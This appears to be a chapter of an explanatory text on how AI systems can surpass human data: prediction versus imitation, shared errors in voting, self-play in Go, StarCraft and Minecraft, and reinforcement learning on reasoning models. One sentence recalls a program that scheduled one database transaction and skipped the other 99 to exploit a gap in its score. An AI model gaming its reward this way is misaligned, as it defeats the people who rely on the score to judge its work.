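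One of his examples is a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. A person writes "8,633, 89, 97" by picking 89 and 97 and multiplying them. A model that reads from left to right reads 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. If each prime has 300 digits, a computer can still multiply them almost instantly, but no publicly known method can recover them from the product in a practical amount of time.

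The same is true of more ordinary text. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* mentions the results section of a scientific paper. The scientists only had to report what they found, but a model would have to foresee the outcome to predict the numbers well. Similarly, people make mistakes without effort, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires understanding that person.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the effect in small experiments. In one, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities, and the model saw the table with some of its columns missing. The model learned to use the columns it had and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence as it went along. The program never had to estimate anything, so the model had learned a method that its source did not use.

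Another experiment suggests that such abilities can be useful elsewhere. Finzi and colleagues trained models on Lichess games written in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position, which is easy to work out from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to infer how the players might have reached it. Models trained on the second format were worse at predicting their text. But after further training on new tasks, they judged which side was ahead more accurately than models trained on the first format, and solved chess puzzles equally well.

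The argument shows that the training penalty can keep favoring improvement beyond human ability, but not that training will produce that improvement. Readers who commented on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out that real networks have limited size and data, and may never come close to perfect prediction. Yudkowsky replied that he was only rebutting the claim that imitation rules out greater ability. He had also written that he did not expect GPT models to factor large numbers.

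Finzi and colleagues measured how quickly the computation a model needs can grow. They used a row of 32 cells, each on or off, and a fixed rule that computes each new row from the one before. The model saw the starting row with some cells hidden and had to predict the row produced by applying the rule four times. It could learn to make the best possible predictions, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if it were testing every combination of their values. Ten hidden cells have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have about a million.

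A model may also gain very little from learning a difficult inference that it seldom needs, as with the dropped glass. If its capacity is limited, it will usually do better by learning something it needs more often.

Even a model that has gained such an ability may not use it to give better answers. If it can tell that a writer is about to make an arithmetic mistake, its best prediction is the mistake. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress playing a less intelligent character. To get the correct sum, someone has to give the model a text that is likely to continue with the correct sum.

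### Errors that everyone shares

The vote among five players worked because their errors were independent. Suppose instead that they all learned from the same book, which gives the wrong move in 30 per cent of positions. In the other 70 per cent, each player is right six times out of seven, with independent errors. Each player is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, and the majority of five is right about 68 per cent of the time. But adding more players can't raise that above 70 per cent, because they all make the book's mistakes. If all their errors were independent, a majority of 101 players would be right 98 per cent of the time.

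*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit when language models vote. Five models from three families answered yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert subjects and future events. Each model answered every question 25 times, giving 125 votes per question. None of the five methods of combining the votes was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On the questions about future events, all five methods did about as well as a coin toss.

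The models often made the same mistakes. When more than one model got a competition maths problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53 per cent of the time. On a small set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was only 5.7 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This low score exaggerates the problem because the exam's creators had removed questions that leading models could answer.

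The voters were models, so the votes don't directly measure how many errors the people who wrote the training text shared. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also showed the models strings of random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance would explain, although there was no right answer. Some shared errors may therefore come from the way developers build and train models rather than from mistakes in human writing.

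Selection can overcome a popular misconception if the experts know better and write most of the text on the subject, but not if the experts are wrong too. Until the early 1980s, medical textbooks mostly blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Doctors and the public broadly agreed, so a model trained on the medical literature of 1980 would have learned the same explanation. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren traced most ulcers to a bacterium by examining patients' stomach tissue and growing the bacterium in a laboratory.

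## Human examples as a starting point later dropped, from AlphaGo to Minecraft

A program that learns a game can correct human errors by testing them, much as Marshall and Warren corrected an error their textbooks shared, because every finished game shows whether the moves that everyone recommends win. Between 2016 and 2025, researchers built several systems that learned first from human play and then from their own play, and they also tried leaving out the human play. Without it, the Go program became stronger, the StarCraft program ended up weaker than the game's easiest built-in opponent, and the Minecraft program never learned to cut down trees reliably.

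### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. With about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game, there are roughly 10^360 possible games, far too many to search.

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, used human games to narrow the search. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe three stages of training:

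1. A network learned to predict the human player's move in 30 million positions from an online Go server. In new positions, its first choice matched the human move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier program.
2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, with a score of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It came to beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games.
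3. Another network learned to predict the winner from the position on the board.

The human games worked badly for the third stage because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and have the same winner, so the network memorised the games. Its error was 0.19 on positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Training it instead on 30 million positions from self-play, each from a different game, made the two errors almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

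During a match, AlphaGo used its networks to guide a search through possible continuations. The first-stage network, trained to imitate human moves, guided this search better than the stronger second-stage network, trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. If so, the imitator gave the search a wider range of good moves to examine, and the search could make up for the imitator's weaker play. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016.

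### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind (2017) wanted to remove the human games because, for some problems, human knowledge is "too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable". Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, present a version called AlphaGo Zero that starts from random parameters and learns only from games against itself. It has a single network, which takes a position and gives a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. Training repeats four steps:

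1. Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations. Each one follows the most promising moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, and the network evaluates that position.
2. The program picks its move according to how often the simulations chose each one.
3. When the game ends, the program applies the rules to determine the winner.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to the search's choices, and its estimates of the winner get closer to the actual results. The improved network then guides the next games.

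In the first step, the most promising move is the one with the largest value of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to so far, P is the probability the network gives to the move, N is the number of times the simulations have tried it, and c is a constant. Early on, the search mostly tries moves to which the network gives a high probability. As the visits add up, the evaluations count for more, so the search can choose a different move.

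Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.1, but 800 of the 1,600 simulations choose it because the positions that follow look good. Training then pushes the network's probability towards 0.5. The penalty has the same logarithmic form as in pretraining, with the search's choices in place of a human writer's. AlphaGo Zero therefore still learns by copying, but it copies its own search, which plays better than the network alone.

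The method can start from random play because it can learn something from every game of Go. Even when two players are equally bad, one of them wins, and because each has about an even chance, the result provides close to one bit of information.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat that older version by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's AI chips while the older version used 48.

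AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, so we can't credit the whole 100–0 result to the absence of human games. In tests on a fixed set of games, two changes to the network's design each added about 600 Elo points. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games.

Silver and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a second network of the same design on human games. It matched the human move 60.4 per cent of the time. It predicted the moves and results of professional games better than the self-taught network did, and at first it also played better. But the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours and finished much stronger. Predicting what people will play is a different task from finding the winning move, and the two differ more once a player is better than the people it predicts.

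This experiment compared pure imitation with pure self-play, so it didn't test whether starting with human games and then switching to self-play would have done better. The closest test is a match against AlphaGo Master, which started with human games and then used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero. Master had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online, but a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. The match shows that the human games were unnecessary, but not that they did any harm, because Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board. Silver and colleagues estimate that learning without human games took only a few more hours.

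AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use and later preferred some that were previously unknown. It learned about "ladders", in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, only late in its training, although human beginners learn about them early.

Later in 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* introduced AlphaZero, DeepMind's more general version of the method. Starting from random play each time, AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) within 24 hours. It beat the leading chess program, Stockfish, whose rules for judging positions experts had refined over many years. AlphaZero did so while examining about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out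 that many people had expected such different games to need different programs.

### AlphaStar and the limits of self-play

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units. There are about 10^26 possible actions at each step, and a game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions.

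*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's program AlphaStar. The program first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent, and this imitation alone made it better than 84 per cent of ranked human players. After 44 days of reinforcement learning, it was better than 99.8 per cent of them.

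The researchers then measured how much the human data contributed. To save computation, they used one map and one of the game's three factions, and limited reinforcement learning to 10 billion steps. The ratings are on an Elo scale where a bot that never acts scores 0.

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| The game's built-in "very easy" bot | 418 |
| The game's built-in "elite" bot | 603 |
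| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| Same, with a penalty for moving away from the imitator | 1,400 |
| Same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

Without human data, the program was far worse than the weakest built-in bot. Starting from human data was not enough either, because reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the imitator's rating when nothing kept it close to human play. The last two versions used human data throughout training, which added another 520 points. By the paper's rating formula, a player with that lead wins about nine games in ten.

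To explain the difficulty, Vinyals and colleagues describe a program that has learned to fight with ground units. Flying units could make it stronger, but only if it builds them in the right order and then uses them well, which takes a precise series of actions over thousands of steps. If it builds a few and uses them badly, it loses more often, so reinforcement learning teaches it to stop building them. The imitator has already learned something about how people use flying units, and the penalty keeps it from losing that knowledge before it becomes useful.

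Self-play gave AlphaStar evenly matched opponents, as it had for Go programs, but beating a poor opponent doesn't necessarily lead to good play. Strategies can also form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A program that trains only against its latest version may keep relearning the same three strategies. The researchers therefore built a "league" of almost 900 past and present players, some of which trained specifically to find weaknesses in the main players.

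The test shows that this method needed human data on this budget, but it doesn't prove that StarCraft can't be learned without such data. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a team game of similar complexity, by self-play without human games, and beat a professional team. But people still supplied a good deal of knowledge in other forms. Vinyals and colleagues note that the developers simplified some of the rules, limited the choice of characters, programmed parts of the behaviour by hand and designed rewards for it.

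### Learning Minecraft from videos

Minecraft has no opponent. Players explore a randomly generated world, collect materials and make tools. A common goal for AI systems is to get a diamond. To do this, a player must first collect wood from a tree, then make a wooden pickaxe, a stone pickaxe, a furnace and finally an iron pickaxe.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained a model at OpenAI to play Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard, as a person would, at 20 actions per second. They found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos online and kept 70,000 hours of suitable footage for the model to imitate. As with VideoAgentTrek's tutorial videos, a second model had to infer the players' actions from the footage. The researchers trained it on 1,962 hours of play by paid players whose actions they had logged. Inferring actions is easier than playing because the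 model can look at what happened next.

The imitator alone played poorly, making 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while experienced players made 5.44. It was mainly useful as a starting point for reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues gave rewards for 15 items on the way to a diamond pickaxe, from an eighth of a point for a log to eight points for the pickaxe, and ran about 1.3 million ten-minute attempts.

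| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Result |
|---|---|
| Random parameters | Almost no reward; never collected logs reliably |
| Imitator | Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but never learned to smelt iron |
| Imitator with extra training on videos of the early game | Diamonds in almost 20% of attempts, a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

People given the same goal and the same ten minutes got diamonds in 15 per cent of attempts and the pickaxe in 12 per cent.

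The random starter failed even though the reward scheme gave credit for each stage, because it could hardly ever reach the first one. As with the lock, it needed many correct steps before it got any feedback. To get a log, a player has to hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive steps while facing a tree. If a program presses the button at random half the time, the chance that it presses it on 60 given steps in a row is (1/2)^60, or about one in 10^18. At 20 steps per second, it would wait nearly four billion years on average for such a run.

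Forgetting was a problem here too. When the researchers removed the penalty for moving away from the imitator, the model learned to make planks, sticks and crafting tables and then stopped improving. It had probably lost later skills, such as making a pickaxe, while practising the earlier ones. A model can't be rewarded for using a furnace until it has one, and by then it may have lost the ability to use it.

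### DreamerV3 and diamonds without human data

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) reported in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* that their system DreamerV3 had found diamonds in Minecraft without learning from human play. Nature published a later version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, in 2025.

DreamerV3 has three networks. One, the world model, learns to predict what the game will show and what reward will follow each action. Another estimates future rewards, and the third chooses actions. The second and third train on 16-step sequences generated by the world model, so the system gets much more training than playing the game alone would provide.

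| | Video PreTraining | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human play to imitate | 70,000 hours of video | None |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Simplified commands, with easier block breaking |
| Items that earned a reward | 15 | 12 |
| Length of each attempt | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes |
| Steps of trial and error | About 14 billion | 100 million |
| Hardware | 720 GPUs for 9 days to train the largest imitator | 1 GPU for 9 days |
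| Result | Diamonds in almost 20% of attempts | Every training run found a diamond |

The results in the last row measure different things. A training run contains thousands of attempts and counts as a success if any of them yields a diamond. DreamerV3 could therefore be much less reliable than the OpenAI model and still have a perfect record on this measure. According to Scientific American (2025), DreamerV3 takes around nine days to find at least one diamond, while an expert human needs 20 to 30 minutes.

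The difference in controls matters even more. Hafner and colleagues changed how blocks break because a program that still acts partly at random would struggle to keep a key pressed long enough. The same obstacle stopped the program that began with random actions in OpenAI's experiment. Crafting also took a single command instead of a series of mouse movements.

Other reinforcement learning methods, tested on the same simplified game and also without human data, got as far as the iron pickaxe but never found a diamond. Easier controls and rewards for intermediate items were enough for ordinary methods to complete most of the sequence, and DreamerV3's better learning method accounted for the last step, finding a diamond. Nobody has shown that DreamerV3 could find diamonds with a mouse and keyboard from a random start.

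DreamerV3 also works around how little information rewards provide. In tests on 14 tasks, its performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct what it saw, and less on predicting rewards. Every image gives its world model something to learn, even during the long periods when the agent earns no reward. This signal is similarly rich to the one pretraining gets from human text, but it comes from the agent's own experience.

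### When human data can be dropped

These cases suggest four conditions under which a system can do without human examples. The cases are a few games that differ in many ways, so they are better evidence of what helps than of what is necessary.

AlphaGo Zero relied on a fast and exact simulator. Assuming a game of Go lasts about 200 moves, its first run simulated about 1.6 trillion continuations, which would take 50,000 years at one per second. The simulations also have to follow the real rules, or the program will learn moves that work only in the simulator. A robot in a kitchen can practise only in real time, and its mistakes can break things.

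DreamerV3 partly relaxes this condition by learning its own simulator, but it still needs to play the real game to do so. For this reason, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap returned to recorded play in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). Their system, Dreamer 4, learned a world model from recordings, practised inside it by reinforcement learning, and then collected diamonds in the game without having practised there. The recordings took the place of a simulator and also provided examples to copy.

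All the games here had clear scores. A program can count the territory at the end of a Go game or check whether a Minecraft player has a diamond. These games therefore can't show how well a system would learn with a vague score. Without human examples, the score is the only indication of what counts as good, so any gap in it becomes part of what the system learns. The program that scheduled one database transaction and skipped the other 99 found such a gap.

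A beginner who nearly always loses to a champion learns almost nothing from the results. In self-play, the opponent's strength matches the learner's as it improves, so the games remain informative from the first random moves to superhuman play. AlphaStar's league sometimes selected opponents in proportion to x(1 − x), where x is the learner's chance of winning, which favours even matches. When there is no opponent, as in Minecraft, a series of increasingly difficult tasks can keep the results informative in a similar way.

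Even when both players in a game of Go move at random, one of them wins, but a Minecraft player using a mouse and keyboard at random almost never gets a log. Easier controls made it possible to get a log by chance, and the wooden pickaxe was then close enough to find from there. StarCraft shows that an early reward isn't enough. Each further improvement also has to be close enough to what the system already does that it can get there without a long stretch of worse results. Human examples are most useful for crossing such stretches.

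The value of human data therefore depends heavily on the task. In Go, it saved a few hours of training. In Minecraft played with a mouse and keyboard, 14 billion steps of trial and error without it achieved almost nothing. The cold start problem for language models is much more like the Minecraft case. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, is now trying to extend learning from experience far beyond games, as a later section describes.

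### What people still supplied

Even AlphaGo Zero started with some built-in knowledge of Go. Silver and colleagues list the rules, a method of scoring, the board's grid structure, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. AlphaZero didn't use rotations or reflections and still did slightly better than AlphaGo Zero.

The list covers only knowledge of Go. The researchers also chose a tree search that programmers had developed for Go a decade earlier, and a type of network that had worked well for recognising images. They tuned the search settings using a network from a preliminary run. These choices came from many years of human trial and error, though they contain no examples of good moves. This fits Byrnes's view that engineers can design much of what evolution found by search.

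The rewards in Minecraft contain more specific human knowledge. Baker and colleagues wrote their list by working backwards from the diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds and two sticks, to the iron pickaxe needed to mine diamonds, and so on. The 12 items DreamerV3 was rewarded for follow a similar route. A player who had never heard of Minecraft would have no reason to think that punching a tree was the first step towards a diamond. DreamerV3 had to learn how to get each item, but people had already chosen which items to reward.

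## Reinforcement learning on reasoning and its dependence on the pretrained model

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason by trial and error. The name recalls AlphaGo Zero, which began with random parameters, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero began as a base model that DeepSeek had already pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. "Zero" refers only to the training after that, in which DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and went straight to reinforcement learning.

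### One problem, sixteen answers

Suppose the training problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 999 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. There are 499 multiples of 2 and 199 multiples of 5, and taking both away removes the 99 multiples of 10 twice. The answer is 999 − 499 − 199 + 99 = 400, and anyone who forgets the last step gets 301. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, handles the problem like this:

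1. The model writes 16 answers, each with its own working. Say that four end in 400 and the other 12 in 301 or some other number.
2. A program compares each final number with the stored answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43. Each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
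4. Gradient descent makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to those numbers.

Nobody shows the model how to do the count. If a correct answer includes a remark that the multiples of 10 have been removed twice, the update makes such remarks more likely. It also makes any pointless steps in that answer more likely, because the score applies to the whole answer. Over many problems, though, useful habits, unlike pointless steps, turn up more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

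Rare successes get extra weight. If only one of the 16 answers were correct, it would get +3.87.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The researchers tracked progress on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. The model's accuracy on a single try rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. Both of these final scores are well above the average human contestant's.

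The answers also grew much longer, to thousands of tokens. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became frequent only after step 8,000. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer to about 65,000 tokens, and accuracy jumped.

The reinforcement learning stage used no human examples of reasoning. The model got a reward for a correct result and another for putting its working and its answer in the right places. People still supplied most of the problems, from sources such as exams and programming contests, and the answers for checking the model's results.

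The larger human contribution was in the base model. Guo and colleagues write that its pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore much written reasoning. The model could thus produce plausible solutions from the start, and reinforcement learning could then select from them. At a success rate of 15.6 per cent, a group of 16 answers to a typical question already contained two or three correct ones.

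Some of the web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned to reason from another AI system. To test this, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released before the first commercial reasoning model. It scored 22.3 per cent on the same contest, compared with 7.9 per cent for the ordinary fine-tuned version. The method can therefore work without copying an earlier reasoning model.

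Reinforcement learning on reasoning seems to need a good enough base model. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which made no meaningful progress on AIME and repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek attributes this to the models' size, but Qwen2-Math-7B is no larger than the smaller of the two and did improve. Its specialised maths training may have made up for its size.

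For smaller models, imitation still worked better than searching by reinforcement learning. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0 per cent on AIME after reinforcement learning. Another copy, trained only to imitate about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of DeepSeek's own reasoning models, scored 72.6 per cent. Once one model had done the search, others could acquire much of the result by imitation, as language models had earlier done with human writing.

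DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make its successor, DeepSeek-R1, more readable, the researchers first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples that people had helped to rewrite in a conversational style. After this step, accuracy on AIME was only 59.0 per cent, which they attributed to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 74.0 per cent, and further training raised it to 79.8 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 was more readable than DeepSeek-R1-Zero but only slightly more accurate on AIME.

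### Inventing the problems and scaling up

*Absolute Zero* (2025) removes the human problem set as well. A model proposes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output and to check that it is safe and gives the same result every time. Suppose the program reverses a list and doubles each number, so that 1, 2, 3 becomes 6, 4, 2. This yields three kinds of exercise:

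- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- Given some inputs and outputs, write the program.

In *Absolute Zero*, the computer can check every answer, so nobody has to write a question or an answer key. But the first line of the algorithm requires a pretrained language model. A network with random parameters could not write a program that runs, let alone an interesting one. The method does without the small collection of human-written training problems, but it still depends on the trillions of tokens of human data used in pretraining.

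*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters, without human-written examples of reasoning. The model learned more from each sample than a version with 104 billion parameters and reached a higher level of performance. It also began to check its own work and to try several approaches to the same problem.

Not all of this was spontaneous. In the first stage, the researchers gave longer answers more weight in the training objective because the base model tends to answer briefly. The answers then became too long, so the researchers had the model pick out its shortest correct solutions and cut the redundant parts. They trained the original base model to imitate the result before continuing with reinforcement learning.

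### The habits that pretraining supplied

Base models of the same size can respond very differently to the same training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 per cent.

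The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, abandoning failing approaches, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before reinforcement learning began. To test whether the habits caused the difference, they fine-tuned Llama on a few kinds of examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then repeated the reinforcement learning.

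| What Llama imitated first | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 30% |
| Empty or meaningless working | About 30–35% |
| Correct solutions that show the habits | Matched or beat Qwen |
| Wrong solutions that show the habits | Same as with correct solutions |

The fourth row is the most surprising because it shows that Llama did not need correct solutions to copy. Reinforcement learning could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but Llama had to detect failed attempts and try something else often enough for training to reward it. Without this behavior, extra room for working did not help, as the second row shows.

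The habits can also come from ordinary maths text. Llama again caught up with Qwen when Gandhi and colleagues continued its pretraining on web pages about mathematics, selected to contain more of these habits. Polished proofs rarely show anyone abandoning an approach, so less tidy human writing is especially valuable here. The experiment tested only two small models on one puzzle, but its result is consistent with DeepSeek's experience with base models that failed to improve.

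### Sharpening

Reinforcement learning might add nothing beyond the habits that the base model already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k tries succeeds. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained version did.

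A made-up test with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Before training, the model solves the first problem in 30 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. Training raises the first figure to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero.

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | 64% | Nearly 100% |
| After training | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The model can lose the ability to solve the second problem because it rarely produces a correct answer to reinforce. With groups of eight answers, 85 per cent of groups would contain no correct answer to that problem. Meanwhile, training on the first problem moves the model towards whatever solves that one. Yue and colleagues saw the same trade-off during one training run. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent on a single try, while pass@256 fell steadily.

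Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's score at large k, since a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. The researchers checked the reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The programming results also suggest that luck doesn't explain the base model's score, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

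By contrast, a model trained to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its own base model at every k the researchers measured, so the extra solutions had to come from outside the base model. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning is bounded by the base model, but they left open whether much longer training would change that.

### Expansion

According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), the ProRL project found in 2025 that a model could solve some problems after prolonged reinforcement learning that its base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. With an ordinary language model, however, it is hard to tell whether a strategy is new or was already in the pretraining data. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this difficulty by creating all the data themselves.

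The task uses strings of letters and fixed rules for shortening them. For example, "ae" can become "c", and "bc" can become "a". A small transformer first learned to apply one rule at a time. In the reinforcement learning stage, it had to reduce a long string to a single letter and was rewarded only if that letter was right. It could write at most 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time.

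Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 tries. Afterwards it could solve such problems within 16 tries. It had learned to combine rules into steps that had never appeared in pretraining, such as turning "bae" directly into "a" instead of going through "bc". These combined steps began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single-rule steps after about 12,500.

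The researchers also tried having the model imitate its own successful attempts. The model improved faster at first but then stalled. An attempt can contain an invalid shortcut and still end in the right letter, so imitating the attempt reinforces the shortcut. GRPO also uses failed attempts, so a shortcut that appears mostly in those becomes less likely.

The original model had already learned every rule it needed, and with a higher token limit it might have solved many of the hard problems one step at a time. Reinforcement learning taught it a shorter way to do something it could already do in principle. Still, this was a new procedure, and the model reused it across problems. The researchers found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on a task about simplifying logic circuits.

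### What the gains consist of

Four studies from September and October 2026 take the gains apart, and most of what they find is sharpening.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, sampling the original model 64 times on each.

| Tries per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
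|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the original model succeeds | 24% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The original model could therefore solve all 29 problems. This is a weak test of whether training expands the set of problems a model can solve, because the problems are easy and the original model already solved them about one time in four.

In a related model, much of the early gain from reinforcement learning came from better formatting. Du and colleagues identified internal signals that reinforcement learning had strengthened and found that many concerned line breaks, symbols and the marks around a final answer. Artificially strengthening those signals in the original model raised its score from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent under a strict grader that required the right format, compared with 17.5 per cent after reinforcement learning. Under a grader that ignored format, the scores changed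 much less. But over another 2,000 steps of training, accuracy under this lenient grader rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, so longer training did improve the reasoning.

Some of the accuracy gains from reinforcement learning come from models finishing their answers before the token limit. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 publicly released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the models they were trained from. Yang divided each change in accuracy into finishing before the limit, being right more reliably once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. Finishing accounted for 82 per cent of the change where the starting model often ran out of tokens, while most of the gain came from reliability where it had enough tokens.

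Solving new problems never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. That is striking, because a problem can easily look new after only eight tries. A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving it would fail all eight about two times in three. When Yang examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, about five held up. The 20 included ProRL v2, a later ProRL model, whose gain on physics came from finishing its answers. But all the starting models had already learned to reason from stronger models, which may have left less to discover through reinforcement learning. Yang also tested only maths and physics.

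Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how many of a model's token choices have to change to reproduce the gain from reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever it differed from the original's. This changed about 4 per cent of tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, was enough to recover 35 per cent of the gain.

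The mixture also kept more of the original model's variety. Within 256 tries, it solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model. Although few, the changed tokens had a large effect because each one influenced everything the original model wrote afterwards. Making the original model favour its own most likely answers, which Karan and Du had found very effective on easier maths, brought no consistent gain on AIME.

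Sharpening also occurs in tasks that take many actions. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared 14 base models with their finished versions on three tests of using software tools, including a simulated online shop. They expected base models to do poorly because few web pages show tool use. With 128 tries at each shopping task, Google's Gemma 4 base model with 31 billion parameters solved over 85 per cent of the tasks at least once, while the finished version solved 56 per cent. The base model solved none of the tasks on every try, while the finished version solved 26 per cent of them every time.

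In 36 of the 42 combinations of model and test, the finished version benefited less from extra tries than the base model did. These comparisons are less clean than the others because the developers have not fully disclosed how they trained the finished models, and imitation can sharpen a model too. Oh and colleagues also gave the base models a more forgiving interface and switched off extended reasoning in the finished ones.

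### Why both sides can be right

Much of the dispute depends on how many tries a model gets. A program that picks tokens at random would eventually write every proof, so with unlimited tries no training could expand what a model can solve, while with one try almost any improvement looks like a new ability. Bansal and colleagues saw expansion in a small model but stopped at 32 tries, and in many of Yue and colleagues' tests the base model needed more than that to catch up with the trained one. In practice the useful limit is the number of answers someone can feasibly generate and check.

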